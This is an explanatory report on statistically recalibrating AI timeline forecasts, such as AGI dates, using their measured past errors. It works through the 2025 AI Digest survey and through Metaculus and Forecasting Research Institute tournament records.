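# Statistical recalibration of AI timeline forecasts using their historical errors

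## What it means to correct a timeline forecast for past errors

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as a given score on a mathematics test or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do the intellectual work people do. Some of these forecasts have come due and can be compared with what happened. Recalibration uses the resulting errors to adjust forecasts that are still open. It moves a group's AGI date earlier if the group has usually expected AI milestones later than they came, and it widens the group's ranges if they have usually been too narrow.

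Weather services and central banks routinely make such corrections because their forecasts can be checked every day or every quarter. AI forecasters have a much shorter record to work from, and they can't measure the errors in their forecasts of AGI, the milestone people most want to date, until it arrives.

### What a timeline forecast contains

People usually quote a timeline as a single year, but the forecast behind it is a probability distribution. For each date, the distribution gives the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the date at which that probability reaches 50 percent, and the 10th percentile is the date at which it reaches 10 percent.

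In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows how much uncertainty a single-year forecast leaves out. Ord's example comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon. Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, four years away, and the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord points out that anyone told "four years" would take it to mean something like three to five.

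The milestone needs as much care as the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert on the institute's panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Conditional on that agreement, the median year was 2050. Multiplying 80 percent by the 50 percent implied by a median gives about a 40 percent chance by 2050, so the panel's unconditional median is later than 2050.

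Forecast dates also vary with the definition used. Metaculus, a website that pools public forecasts, includes robotic abilities in its AGI question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises that definition as too strict for anyone interested in remote work or research. The same review describes a 2023 survey of published AI researchers whose median answer was a 50 percent chance by 2047 that AI could do every task better or more cheaply than humans. When the question was about automating every occupation, the answer was a 20 percent chance by 2079. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a gap that large is hard to justify, and an error measured under one wording may not apply to the other.

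Forecasts can also be conditional. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, stated in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, which it had not made clear before. If a government slows AI development and the milestone comes late, the delay is an error in a forecast of what will actually happen, but not in a forecast that assumes the fastest feasible development.

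### Waiting times and an example forecast

Statisticians usually analyze waiting times on a logarithmic scale, which suits timeline forecasts for two reasons. A wait cannot be negative but can be very long, so the distribution is concentrated at early dates and has a long tail of later ones. Errors also tend to grow with the length of the wait. Expecting a milestone in two years and seeing it in one is much the same mistake as expecting it in twenty and seeing it in ten, since both forecasts were twice the actual wait, but the second error is ten times larger when measured in years.

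Using logarithms also gives equal weight to proportional errors in either direction. Suppose one event takes half its forecast wait and another takes double. The ratios of actual to forecast wait are 0.5 and 2, and their average, 1.25, wrongly suggests that events tend to arrive late. The natural logarithms of the ratios are −0.69 and +0.69, which average zero.

The standard choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows the ordinary bell curve. It arises when many independent influences multiply one another. It also looks like what forecasters draw. Ord notes that the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil for the automation of remote work all have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and multiplying every waiting time by a constant is exactly such a stretch. (That is evidence about forecasters' habits, of course,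 and not about AI.)

An invented forecast for AGI serves as an example. It starts in December 2026 and has a median wait of 10 years. Its log standard deviation is 1, so one standard deviation multiplies or divides the wait by about 2.7. The forecast gives a 10 percent chance of AGI within 2.8 years, 24 percent within 5 years, 50 percent within 10 and 90 percent within 36.

The five-year figure is calculated from the natural logarithms of 5, which is 1.61, and of the median, 10, which is 2.30. The difference is −0.69. Because the log standard deviation is 1, five years lies 0.69 standard deviations below the centre of the bell curve, and 24 percent of the curve's area lies below that point.

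A range of 2.8 to 36 years is wide, though narrower than Ord's own 80 percent interval for transformative AI, which runs from 3 to 100 years. A more serious problem is that the lognormal assigns no probability to AGI never arriving. The example implies a 98 percent chance of AGI before 2100, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 80 percent. A forecaster who thinks AGI may never arrive has to state that probability separately.

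### Bias and too little spread

A forecaster is calibrated if events they give a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time, and the same holds for every other probability. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, stress that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness, meaning how narrow the forecast distributions are, depends only on the forecasts. A narrow forecast is more useful than a wide one, provided both are calibrated.

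Timeline forecasts can be miscalibrated in two ways that matter. They can be biased, meaning that they err in one direction on average, as when milestones keep arriving before their forecast medians. They can also be overconfident, meaning that their spread is too narrow. In that case the medians may be right on average, but outcomes fall far from them on both sides too often. A forecaster can have either fault without the other, and each needs a different correction.

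A forecaster can correct bias by shifting the distribution. If past waits have typically been 0.7 times as long as forecast, the forecaster multiplies every waiting time in the example by 0.7. If the distribution has too little spread, the forecaster can widen it around the same median, for instance by raising the log standard deviation from 1 to 1.4.

| Example forecast | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
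|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.8 years | 10 years | 36 years | 5% | 24% | 50% | 76% |
| Shifted (waits × 0.7) | 1.9 years | 7 years | 25 years | 11% | 37% | 64% | 85% |
| Widened (log standard deviation 1.4) | 1.7 years | 10 years | 60 years | 13% | 31% | 50% | 69% |

Shifting the forecast earlier and widening it both raise the chance of AGI within five years, and widening raises the chance within two years slightly more than shifting does. A forecaster who corrects only for overconfidence can therefore assign a higher probability to AGI arriving soon, without any evidence that AI is progressing faster than forecast. The two corrections have opposite effects on the chance that AGI takes more than 20 years, which shifting lowers and widening raises.

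To find out which fault a record has, we can look at the percentile at which each outcome fell within its own forecast. Over many calibrated forecasts, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. According to Gneiting and colleagues, biased forecasts tend to produce a triangular histogram, with outcomes clustered towards one end, while overconfident forecasts tend to produce a U-shaped one, with outcomes clustered at both ends.

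Bias and overconfidence are easy to confuse in timeline forecasts. If a forecaster issues many forecasts shaped like the example, and the true waits follow either the shifted distribution in the table or the widened one, about 18 percent of milestones arrive before the forecast's 10th percentile, compared with 10 percent for a calibrated forecaster. The two cases differ at the late end, where 5 percent of milestones arrive after the 90th percentile if the forecaster is biased and 18 percent if the forecaster is overconfident. These late arrivals take the longest to observe.

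A flat chart doesn't guarantee good forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues discuss an imaginary master forecaster who assigns each task at random to one of three students. One student always forecasts too high, another always forecasts too low, and the third gives ranges that are too wide. The chart of their pooled forecasts is almost perfectly flat. A record of AI forecasts could also produce a flat chart if it predicted progress that was too slow for one kind of question and too fast for another.

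Weather forecasters have corrected the centre and the spread of a forecast together. In *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005) started from five computer forecasts of the same weather over the Pacific Northwest, 48 hours ahead. They used regression to correct the centre, then set the variance to a constant plus a multiple of the disagreement among the five forecasts. For air pressure, intervals meant to contain the outcome two-thirds of the time did so 65.9 percent of the time. The combined correction also gave much better calibration than removing the bias alone. They estimated its coefficients from a sliding window of the previous 40 days, whereas AI forecasters lack such a frequent supply of new outcomes.

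### From a hunch to a rule

An informal version of the argument appeared in 2022, in the comments under Eli Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective*. Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster who later worked on *AI 2027*, and the crowd had both badly underestimated AI progress on MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. A commenter argued that because progress had repeatedly been faster than forecast, forecasters should probably expect human-level AI sooner as well. The commenter also argued that they should trust detailed reasoning about AI less, since it had mostly turned out wrong, and rely more on how quickly technology in general has solved hard problems.

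These lessons may move a forecast in different directions. The commenter's rough tally of past technical challenges suggested a median of about 35 years, before accounting for the speed of recent AI progress. Lifland's median by then was about 2050, or 28 years away. Trusting the detailed model less could therefore have given Lifland a later date.

Lifland accepted part of the argument, and the MATH result was one reason for moving that median earlier from about 2060. But Lifland warned against reading much into a few data points and cited an earlier analysis of Metaculus questions that had found weak evidence of the opposite error. On questions with numerical answers, Lifland's own past forecasts were also too narrow, with outcomes falling too often in the least likely 5 percent of the distribution. This record therefore supported both an earlier date and a wider range. Lifland adjusted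 the date intuitively according to how surprising the test results were, and described this method as "very brittle".

People who distrust detailed models now have a better-known example in Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020. The model used comparisons with biology to estimate when AI developers could afford enough computing power to train transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, most of the assumptions that critics attacked have held up, yet the forecast, centred on the 2050s, looks about twenty years too late. Those twenty years are the gap between an old forecast and newer ones, so they don't measure the forecast's actual error.

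There is also reason to doubt that surprising results on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) should change forecast AGI dates at all. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a group not to update much after they overshot on 2025, because people hold late AGI dates for different reasons. Unexpectedly fast results are evidence against late dates that rest on slow benchmark progress, but they change little for people who think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI.

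Three methods replace the intuitive adjustment with a rule. Scaling compares actual progress with forecast progress on resolved questions, then lengthens or shortens the remaining wait for AGI by the same ratio. Regression fits a line to past pairs of forecasts and outcomes, then uses it to correct an open forecast. The interval method uses the size of past errors to set the width of a range around the new forecast.

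Corrections based on past errors all assume that future errors will resemble past ones. *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* (2017), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper on the US Federal Reserve's methods, notes that structural change can alter how predictable an economy is, and that there is evidence of large changes over the preceding 30 years. The Federal Reserve's policymakers therefore consider historical errors alongside their own judgement of whether the outlook is more uncertain than usual. Judgement alone would not be safer, because psychological studies find that people regularly give ranges that are too narrow, even when they are experts or have been warned about the problem.

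Correcting a forecast for past errors assumes that new forecasts will err in similar ways. When economists correct inflation forecasts, the past and new forecasts at least concern the same quantity. A correction to an AGI forecast has to apply errors from predicting test scores a year or two ahead to a different kind of event that may be decades away.

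## How a resolved forecast becomes a measured error

AI forecasts may predict when a milestone will arrive, what value a quantity will have on a fixed date, or whether something will happen by a deadline. An AGI forecast predicts a date, but many of the AI forecasts that have resolved predicted values or yes/no outcomes. Anyone using their errors to correct an AGI date must first convert them into errors in time, which requires further assumptions.

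### Dates

For a date question, the usual measure is the time ratio:

time ratio = actual waiting time ÷ forecast waiting time

The time ratio is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, both counted from the day of the forecast. The forecast wait is normally the median. If a forecast had a median of ten years and AGI arrived after seven, the time ratio would be 0.7, and the log error, its natural logarithm, would be −0.36.

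Medical statisticians use the same measure for survival times. In *Cognitive impairment three months after surgery is an independent predictor of survival*, a study of people with brain tumours, a time ratio of 0.70 means that one group's median survival is 70 percent of another's. *Survival Analysis Part II* describes the underlying model, which stretches or shrinks a whole survival curve along the time axis by a constant factor. Shifting a timeline forecast does the same to its distribution.

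Businesses more often measure errors as a percentage of the actual value, but that would be a poor choice here because it systematically favours methods whose predictions are too low, as Tofallis (2021) explains in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*. A forecast wait that is too short can miss by at most 100 percent of the actual wait, while one that is too long can miss by any amount, so a timelines contest scored this way would reward people for naming early dates. Tofallis prefers the logarithm of prediction divided by outcome, which is the log error with its sign reversed. The log error also has no units, as *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics* (2018) points out, so errors on waits of months and of decades can be averaged together.

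Time ratios can mislead when waits are short. A forecast wait of one month and an actual wait of three give the same ratio as 10 years and 30, but the first miss could come entirely from a laboratory publishing its results late. Until the milestone arrives, the time elapsed gives only a lower limit on the ratio. Some loose public predictions still convert easily to time ratios. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judges that what AI company leaders expected in six months took six to 18, a ratio between 1 and 3.

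### Values on a fixed date

Suppose a model scores 20 percent on a test, a forecaster expects 60 percent in a year, and the best score turns out to be 80. The forecaster expected a rise of 40 points and the actual rise was 60, so progress was 1.5 times as fast as forecast. That figure is the pace multiplier:

pace multiplier = (outcome − starting value) ÷ (forecast − starting value)

For a quantity that grows by multiples, such as revenue, logarithms make more sense:

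pace multiplier = ln(outcome ÷ starting value) ÷ ln(forecast ÷ starting value)

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses such a multiplier, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. If progress is steady, the time ratio is 1 divided by the multiplier. At 1.5 times the forecast pace, the 60 percent score would have arrived after eight months instead of twelve.

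The multiplier becomes unstable when the forecast is close to the starting value. If a forecaster expects a rise of one point and the actual rise is three, the multiplier is 3 for a miss of two points. The multiplier is undefined for a forecast of no change, because the formula divides by zero.

The time ratio and the pace multiplier use only the forecast's median, while the outcome percentile uses the whole distribution. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) gives this percentile as u = F(y), where y is the value that occurred and F(y) is the probability the forecaster had assigned to that value or anything lower. In the example forecast, arrival after seven years falls at the 36th percentile, which is unremarkable. If the forecaster had used the same median with a log standard deviation of 0.25, the same arrival would fall at the 8th percentile, although the time ratio would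 still be 0.7.

Over many calibrated forecasts, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12 (*Combining Predictive Distributions*, 2011). Overconfident forecasts give u a larger variance.

Forecasting sites often display only quartiles, which give a range for the outcome's percentile but not its exact value. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) had quartiles of 90.5, 94.2 and 96.9 percent, from ten forecasters, for the best score on a software test by the end of 2025. The outcome was 80.9. For a mathematics test, Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had quartiles of 52.0, 65.7 and 78.5, from 15 forecasters, and the outcome was 40.7. Both outcomes fell below the 25th percentile. Even an exact percentile wouldn't give the size of the miss, since the median of a very wide forecast can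 be far from the outcome while the outcome still falls near the 50th percentile.

### Yes/no questions

The standard measure for yes/no forecasts comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to state anything but their real probabilities. For one yes/no question it amounts to:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

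The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the scores are averaged over all questions. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. Brier's original version also counts the error on the probability of "no", which doubles every score. On that scale, a forecaster in Brier's example scored 0.19 over ten rain forecasts. Someone who knew only that it would rain on three of the ten occasions, and gave 30 percent each time, would have scored 0.42.

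Brier also compared forecast probabilities with how often rain fell. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain fell only half the time when the forecaster had given it a probability of 80 percent or more. Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale, which is the simplest form of recalibration.

A rougher check is to add up the probabilities and compare the sum with the number of events that happened. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, an AI explainer website, asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Some questions concerned the risk ratings OpenAI gave its own models under its Preparedness Framework. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for cybersecurity, 65 percent for model autonomy, and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These probabilities add up to 1.55 expected rises, but all three ratings rose,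 according to Epoch AI's analysis. A fourth question, on persuasion, became void when OpenAI dropped the category.

The probabilities add up to 1.55 expected rises, but three occurred. The Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent every time. If the probabilities were exactly right and the events were independent, all three would still happen 12 percent of the time. The score also depends on how the biological-risk question is resolved. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, their May 2025 interim review of the survey, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) expected to rule that question ambiguous because OpenAI had replaced its framework. Without it, the Brier score is 0.14, which looks respectable.

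These scores don't measure how early or late an event came. Binksmith and colleagues could already mark the cybersecurity and autonomy questions "yes" in May, but forecasts on them would have scored the same if the rises had come on 31 December. A "no" could mean that an event came a week after the deadline or that it will never come.

To correct forecast dates using a surprising count, we have to assume a shape for the forecast distribution. Suppose forecasters give many milestones a 24 percent chance of arriving within five years, as the example forecast does for AGI, and 37 percent arrive. Actual waits might be about 0.7 times as long as forecast, or the medians might be right and the log standard deviation about 2.1 instead of 1. We can't tell which from the count alone.

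### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The rest of the AI Digest survey concerned quantities, so it provides a whole set of errors to work through. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Most people found it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI reports that 73 percent claimed some professional or academic experience of AI, and that 80 percent of those had five years or less. A few were prominent forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, who finished third, and Peter Wildeford, who finished 14th.

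These forecasters already expected AI to move fast. Half of them expected machines that could do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from such machines above 10 percent. Their errors therefore don't represent those of all forecasters, because people who expected slower progress would have had larger pace multipliers on the same outcomes.

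The published forecast for each question is the median of the respondents' medians, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. All questions were optional, so the group of respondents differed by question, from 380 people for RE-Bench to 317 for revenue and public concern.

The table gives the starting values, forecasts and outcomes that Epoch AI published. The multipliers are this report's own calculations from those figures. They use the linear formula for the five benchmarks and the logarithmic one for revenue and public concern. The last column replaces the starting values for SWE-Bench Verified and FrontierMath with the higher scores of o3, a model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

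| Question | Start, before o3 | Median forecast | Outcome | Pace multiplier | Multiplier from o3's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 | 1.35 |
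| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Geometric mean of the first six | | | | 1.20 | 1.14 |

RE-Bench is the only benchmark here without a percentage score. A solution scores 0 if it performs as well as the code supplied with the problem and 1 if it matches a strong reference solution, so one that beats the reference scores above 1. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

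The geometric mean comes from averaging the log errors and converting back. The six log errors are 0.06, −0.24, 0.55, 0.30, 0.02 and 0.42. Their average is 0.186, which converts to a multiplier of 1.20. On this measure, AI progressed about 20 percent faster in 2025 than the group expected. The average leaves out public concern, which measures attention to AI more than progress in it.

Respondents could also give ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the outcome, and between 111 and 149 people did so for each question. The share of ranges that contained the outcome ran from 87 percent on SWE-Bench Verified down to 58 percent on revenue. These shares are weaker evidence about calibration than they seem, because everyone answering a question faces the same outcome. On revenue, a single surprise caused about 47 of the 111 ranges to miss.

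### Which starting value?

A pace multiplier depends on the starting value as much as on the forecast. Of the respondents the organisers scored, 138 answered before o3's announcement and 275 after it, so a pre-o3 starting value is out of date for about two-thirds of them. The effect is largest on SWE-Bench Verified, where the forecast of 88 percent was 33 points above the old best score but only 16 above o3's 71.7 percent. The same shortfall is therefore a much larger share of the predicted rise when that rise is measured from o3's score.

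Using o3's score isn't clearly right either. Binksmith and colleagues excluded it because o3 had five attempts at each problem and their rules allowed only one. The best score they accepted from December 2024 was 62 percent, which gives a multiplier of 0.73.

FrontierMath looks like the group's best forecast, with a multiplier near 1 from either start, only because two poor forecasts happened to balance. The median among people who answered before o3 was below 24 percent, a level o3 reached before 2024 ended, and their multiplier is above 1.75. According to Epoch AI, the median among those who answered afterwards was too high, so their multiplier is below 1.

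The organisers sometimes supplied a starting value that was too low. They told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had measured OpenAI's o1 at 45 percent. Using 45 percent as the starting value raises the Cybench multiplier from 1.74 to 2.18.

Revenue is harder to correct because the same correction can make the error larger or smaller, depending on what we think respondents were forecasting. The supplied figure of $4.7 billion relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the year-end total at about $6.4 billion. If we keep the $16 billion forecast and change only the starting figure, the multiplier rises from 1.52 to 1.70. But many respondents seem to have multiplied the supplied figure by a growth rate. Cotra forecast about $17 billion and later concluded, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, that she must have reached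 this number that way. Respondents who did this were predicting that revenue would grow 3.4 times, and it actually grew 4.75 times from the corrected start. Comparing those growth rates lowers the multiplier to 1.27.

The outcomes are uncertain too. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3 percent and later corrected it to 72.6, which raised the multiplier from 1.18 to 1.35. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The RE-Bench result covers five of the seven problems, and the Cybench result covers 39 of the 40. According to the changelog on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, an upgrade to its testing set-up in February 2026 improved models' scores on that benchmark significantly, so part of any score miss can come from how the test was run.

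### Ceilings and scales

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100 percent, which limits how large a pace multiplier can be. A perfect score would have given a multiplier of 2.41 on Cybench but only 1.36 on SWE-Bench Verified, because the SWE-Bench Verified forecast was already close to 100 percent. Progress had much more room to fall short of that forecast than to exceed it, and this asymmetry pulls the average multiplier down.

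The practical ceiling may be lower still. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on SWE-Bench Verified had together solved 87 percent of the problems. If that were the ceiling, no model could have reached the forecast. OpenAI later audited 138 problems that o3 could not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4 percent of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If all 82 were unsolvable, scores could not exceed about 84 percent. At least some were evidently solvable, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went on to score 93.9 percent. It is therefore unclear how much of the 2025 shortfall was due to slow progress and how much to flaws in the benchmark.

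Log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, can allow for the ceiling because a rise from 90 to 95 percent is larger on this scale than one from 50 to 55. Using log-odds for the four percentage benchmarks lowers the SWE-Bench Verified multiplier to 0.69 and raises Cybench's to 1.93. The mean of the six multipliers stays at 1.20, partly by luck. Measuring revenue in plain dollars instead of on a logarithmic scale raises its multiplier from 1.52 to 2.27 and the mean to 1.29. The logarithmic scale for revenue is easier to defend because respondents were mostly thinking in growth rates, but it was still chosen after the results were known.

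### A missed score is not a measured delay

If progress were steady, a pace multiplier of 1.20 would mean a time ratio of 0.83, with milestones taking 17 percent less time than forecast. The survey does not measure the time ratio, because it records scores at the end of 2025, not when each one passed its forecast level.

Progress on these tests was also far from steady. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2 to 24 percent with a single announcement, more than half of the rise the median respondent expected by the end of 2025. A forecaster could misdate such a jump by months and still predict the year-end score almost exactly.

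At the end of 2025, the best score on SWE-Bench Verified was 7.1 points short of the forecast 88 percent. We can estimate the delay by extending the trend. Closing the gap would take about three more months at the average pace since the starting score of 55 percent, or about nine at the slower pace since o3's 71.7 percent.

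## What the scored AI forecasts show

The AI Digest survey covers one year and one group of forecasters, who on average expected AI to progress a little more slowly than it did. Six other records, published between July 2021 and October 2026, cover more people and a longer period, but the direction of the error varies among them.

### Metaculus questions up to 2021

In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, reviewed all 259 AI questions on Metaculus and compared the outcomes of the resolved ones with what the site's users had forecast. Dillon used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, to exclude forecasts made when the answer was already obvious. At that point the median question had only 39 forecasts on the main site and 12 on a separate AI section.

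Only seven of the 41 questions about dates had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. Questions about events that happen early always resolve first, though, and across all 41 questions slightly fewer events had happened than the forecasts implied.

Questions about quantities avoid this problem because they resolve on a fixed date whatever the answer. Dillon found 16 that clearly bore on the speed or safety of AI progress, and counted worse news for safety as faster progress. Eight outcomes were on the fast side of the forecast and eight on the slow side, but 14 of the 16 fell outside the forecast's middle 50 percent, when only about eight should have. A calculation from these counts puts the chance of calibrated forecasts missing at least 14 times at about 0.2 percent, if the questions were independent. The forecasts were therefore overconfident, but showed no sign of bias toward faster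 or slower progress. The two outcomes inside the range were both counts of research papers, which Dillon thought forecasters could mostly predict by extending a trend.

The results of the yes/no questions suggest that AI progress was slower than forecast. There were 41 questions on whether some development would happen by a deadline, which was always less than a year away and within 77 days for half of them. The median forecasts implied about 17.5 events, and 11 happened. Dillon put the chance of 11 or fewer at 2.5 percent if the forecasts were right and the questions independent. The questions probably weren't independent, since a slow spell in AI research can delay many events at once, so the result is less surprising than the 2.5 percent suggests. The chance rises to 25 percent using the more cautious forecasts at the crowd's 25th percentile.

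This excess of expected events doesn't show up in the Brier score. The forecasts scored 0.2027, and their expected score would have been 0.2032 if they had been perfectly calibrated. Someone who looked only at the score would conclude that the forecasts needed no correction.

Some forecasts also failed for reasons that had little to do with how capable AI was. Scores on certain benchmarks did not improve because nobody seemed to have tried to raise them. One system met a question's technical criteria, but its developers had not submitted the result to a journal, which the question also required. Another forecast was far off because Bitcoin mining raised the price of graphics chips. A forecaster who moved an AGI date later because of errors like these would be correcting for question wording and hardware prices.

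### A correction that helped and hurt

Two years later, a critic described Metaculus's AI forecasts as close to chance, based on a subset of its questions. Metaculus replied in 2023 with a review of all 152 of its resolved AI questions, 64 yes/no and 88 with answers on a continuous scale. The community's Brier score on the yes/no questions was 0.207, against 0.25 for always answering 50 percent. Many of the questions were close calls, so even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

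The review scored the continuous questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the average of the Brier scores for the yes/no question "will the answer be at or below this value?" across every possible value. The community scored 0.096, while a forecast that gave every permitted value the same probability would have scored 0.172.

Neither score measures whether progress was faster or slower than forecast, and Metaculus referred readers to Dillon's study for that. In its review, however, Metaculus did test a recalibration rule on AI questions. It computed a second forecast alongside the community's median, giving more weight to people with good records and then pushing the result towards the extremes to offset known human biases. Compared with the median, this improved the Brier score on yes/no questions by about 12 percent, from 0.207 to 0.182, but worsened the CRPS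 on continuous questions by about 7 percent, from 0.096 to 0.103.

In the comments on the review, Metaculus explained that the community's worst continuous forecasts had already been overconfident, and pushing them further made them more overconfident. The rule therefore worked for one type of question but made forecasts worse on another, even on the same site and subject. Forecasts of AGI dates are continuous, so a correction learned from yes/no questions could easily make them worse.

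### Benchmarks against everything else

In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a forecasting tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money and question horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, calculated where each outcome fell in its forecast distribution, reversing the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress.

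There was no evidence of bias across all the questions pooled, since a statistical test could not distinguish the outcome percentiles from an even spread. Prieto then split the questions into four kinds. Scores on machine-learning benchmarks came in higher than forecast, while computing power and the number of papers published in AI subfields came in lower. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, came in slightly lower, but chance could explain the difference. The gap between benchmarks and the other kinds was statistically significant, though less clearly so for economic measures.

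The crowd erred in opposite directions in different categories, so a single correction estimated from all 69 questions would have been close to zero and left every category's error in place.

The implications for AGI depend on which category of question is the better guide. Prieto doubted that some of the non-benchmark questions measured AI progress. One set tracked the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest lack the graphics chips that AI uses. Paper counts over six months may depend on when conference deadlines fall. Without those questions, the tournament is evidence that forecasters expected too little progress. But benchmarks are imperfect too, and Prieto's results are also consistent with AI doing surprisingly well on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind. Most of the questions resolved before or soon after the release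 of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they can't show how far that gap has since closed.

Forecasts that were too optimistic tended to be far too optimistic. When the outcome fell below the median forecast, it was more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, only one in five outcomes below the median would be below the 10th percentile. A test that pools all the forecasts can fail to detect this kind of overconfidence, especially with only 69 questions.

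The choice of score affects how good the forecasts look. About 70 percent of the tournament forecasts beat a uniform distribution on Metaculus's logarithmic score, which Prieto called narrowly better than chance, whereas Metaculus's own review found a comfortable margin over the same baseline using CRPS. The questions only partly overlapped, but the logarithmic score also penalizes confident misses much more heavily, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The studies also took forecasts at different times: Dillon a quarter of the way through the time a question was open, Metaculus averaged over that whole time, and Prieto when the question closed.

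Prieto found no decline in accuracy as the gap between a question's closing and its resolution grew. The comparison covered only gaps of under one year to about two years, so it gives limited support for applying short-range errors to AGI forecasts.

An earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, drew on a mix of the site's top forecasters and AI safety experts. Forecasts on its 34 resolved questions showed no bias either. There was very weak evidence that probabilities on the yes/no questions were too close to 50 percent, which fits with the success of Metaculus's sharpening rule on yes/no questions.

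### The 2022 tournament

The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress is stronger in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either subject experts or superforecasters, who are generalists with an outstanding record of predicting mostly political and economic events. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had incentives to share their best arguments over the four months, but neither group changed the other's views much.

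The institute's summary, written with Rose Hadshar, gives the group sizes as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but one of its tables shows 88 superforecasters answering a question about AI risk, so the two totals are probably swapped. The experts came from several fields, and only about 30 AI specialists answered the questions on AI risk, so the expert figures on AI may be based on about that many people.

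By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
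| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures are most naturally read as probabilities of a result at least as good as the actual one. For a calibrated group, they would average about 50 percent over many questions. On that reading, the experts' outcomes fell at roughly the 79th, 75th, 57th and 91st percentiles. None of these is a serious miss on its own, but all four are on the same side, which counts against the experts. The superforecasters did worse, with outcomes at about the 91st, 93rd, 80th and 98th percentiles. All four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved over the same three years, so they provide much less evidence than four independent tests would.

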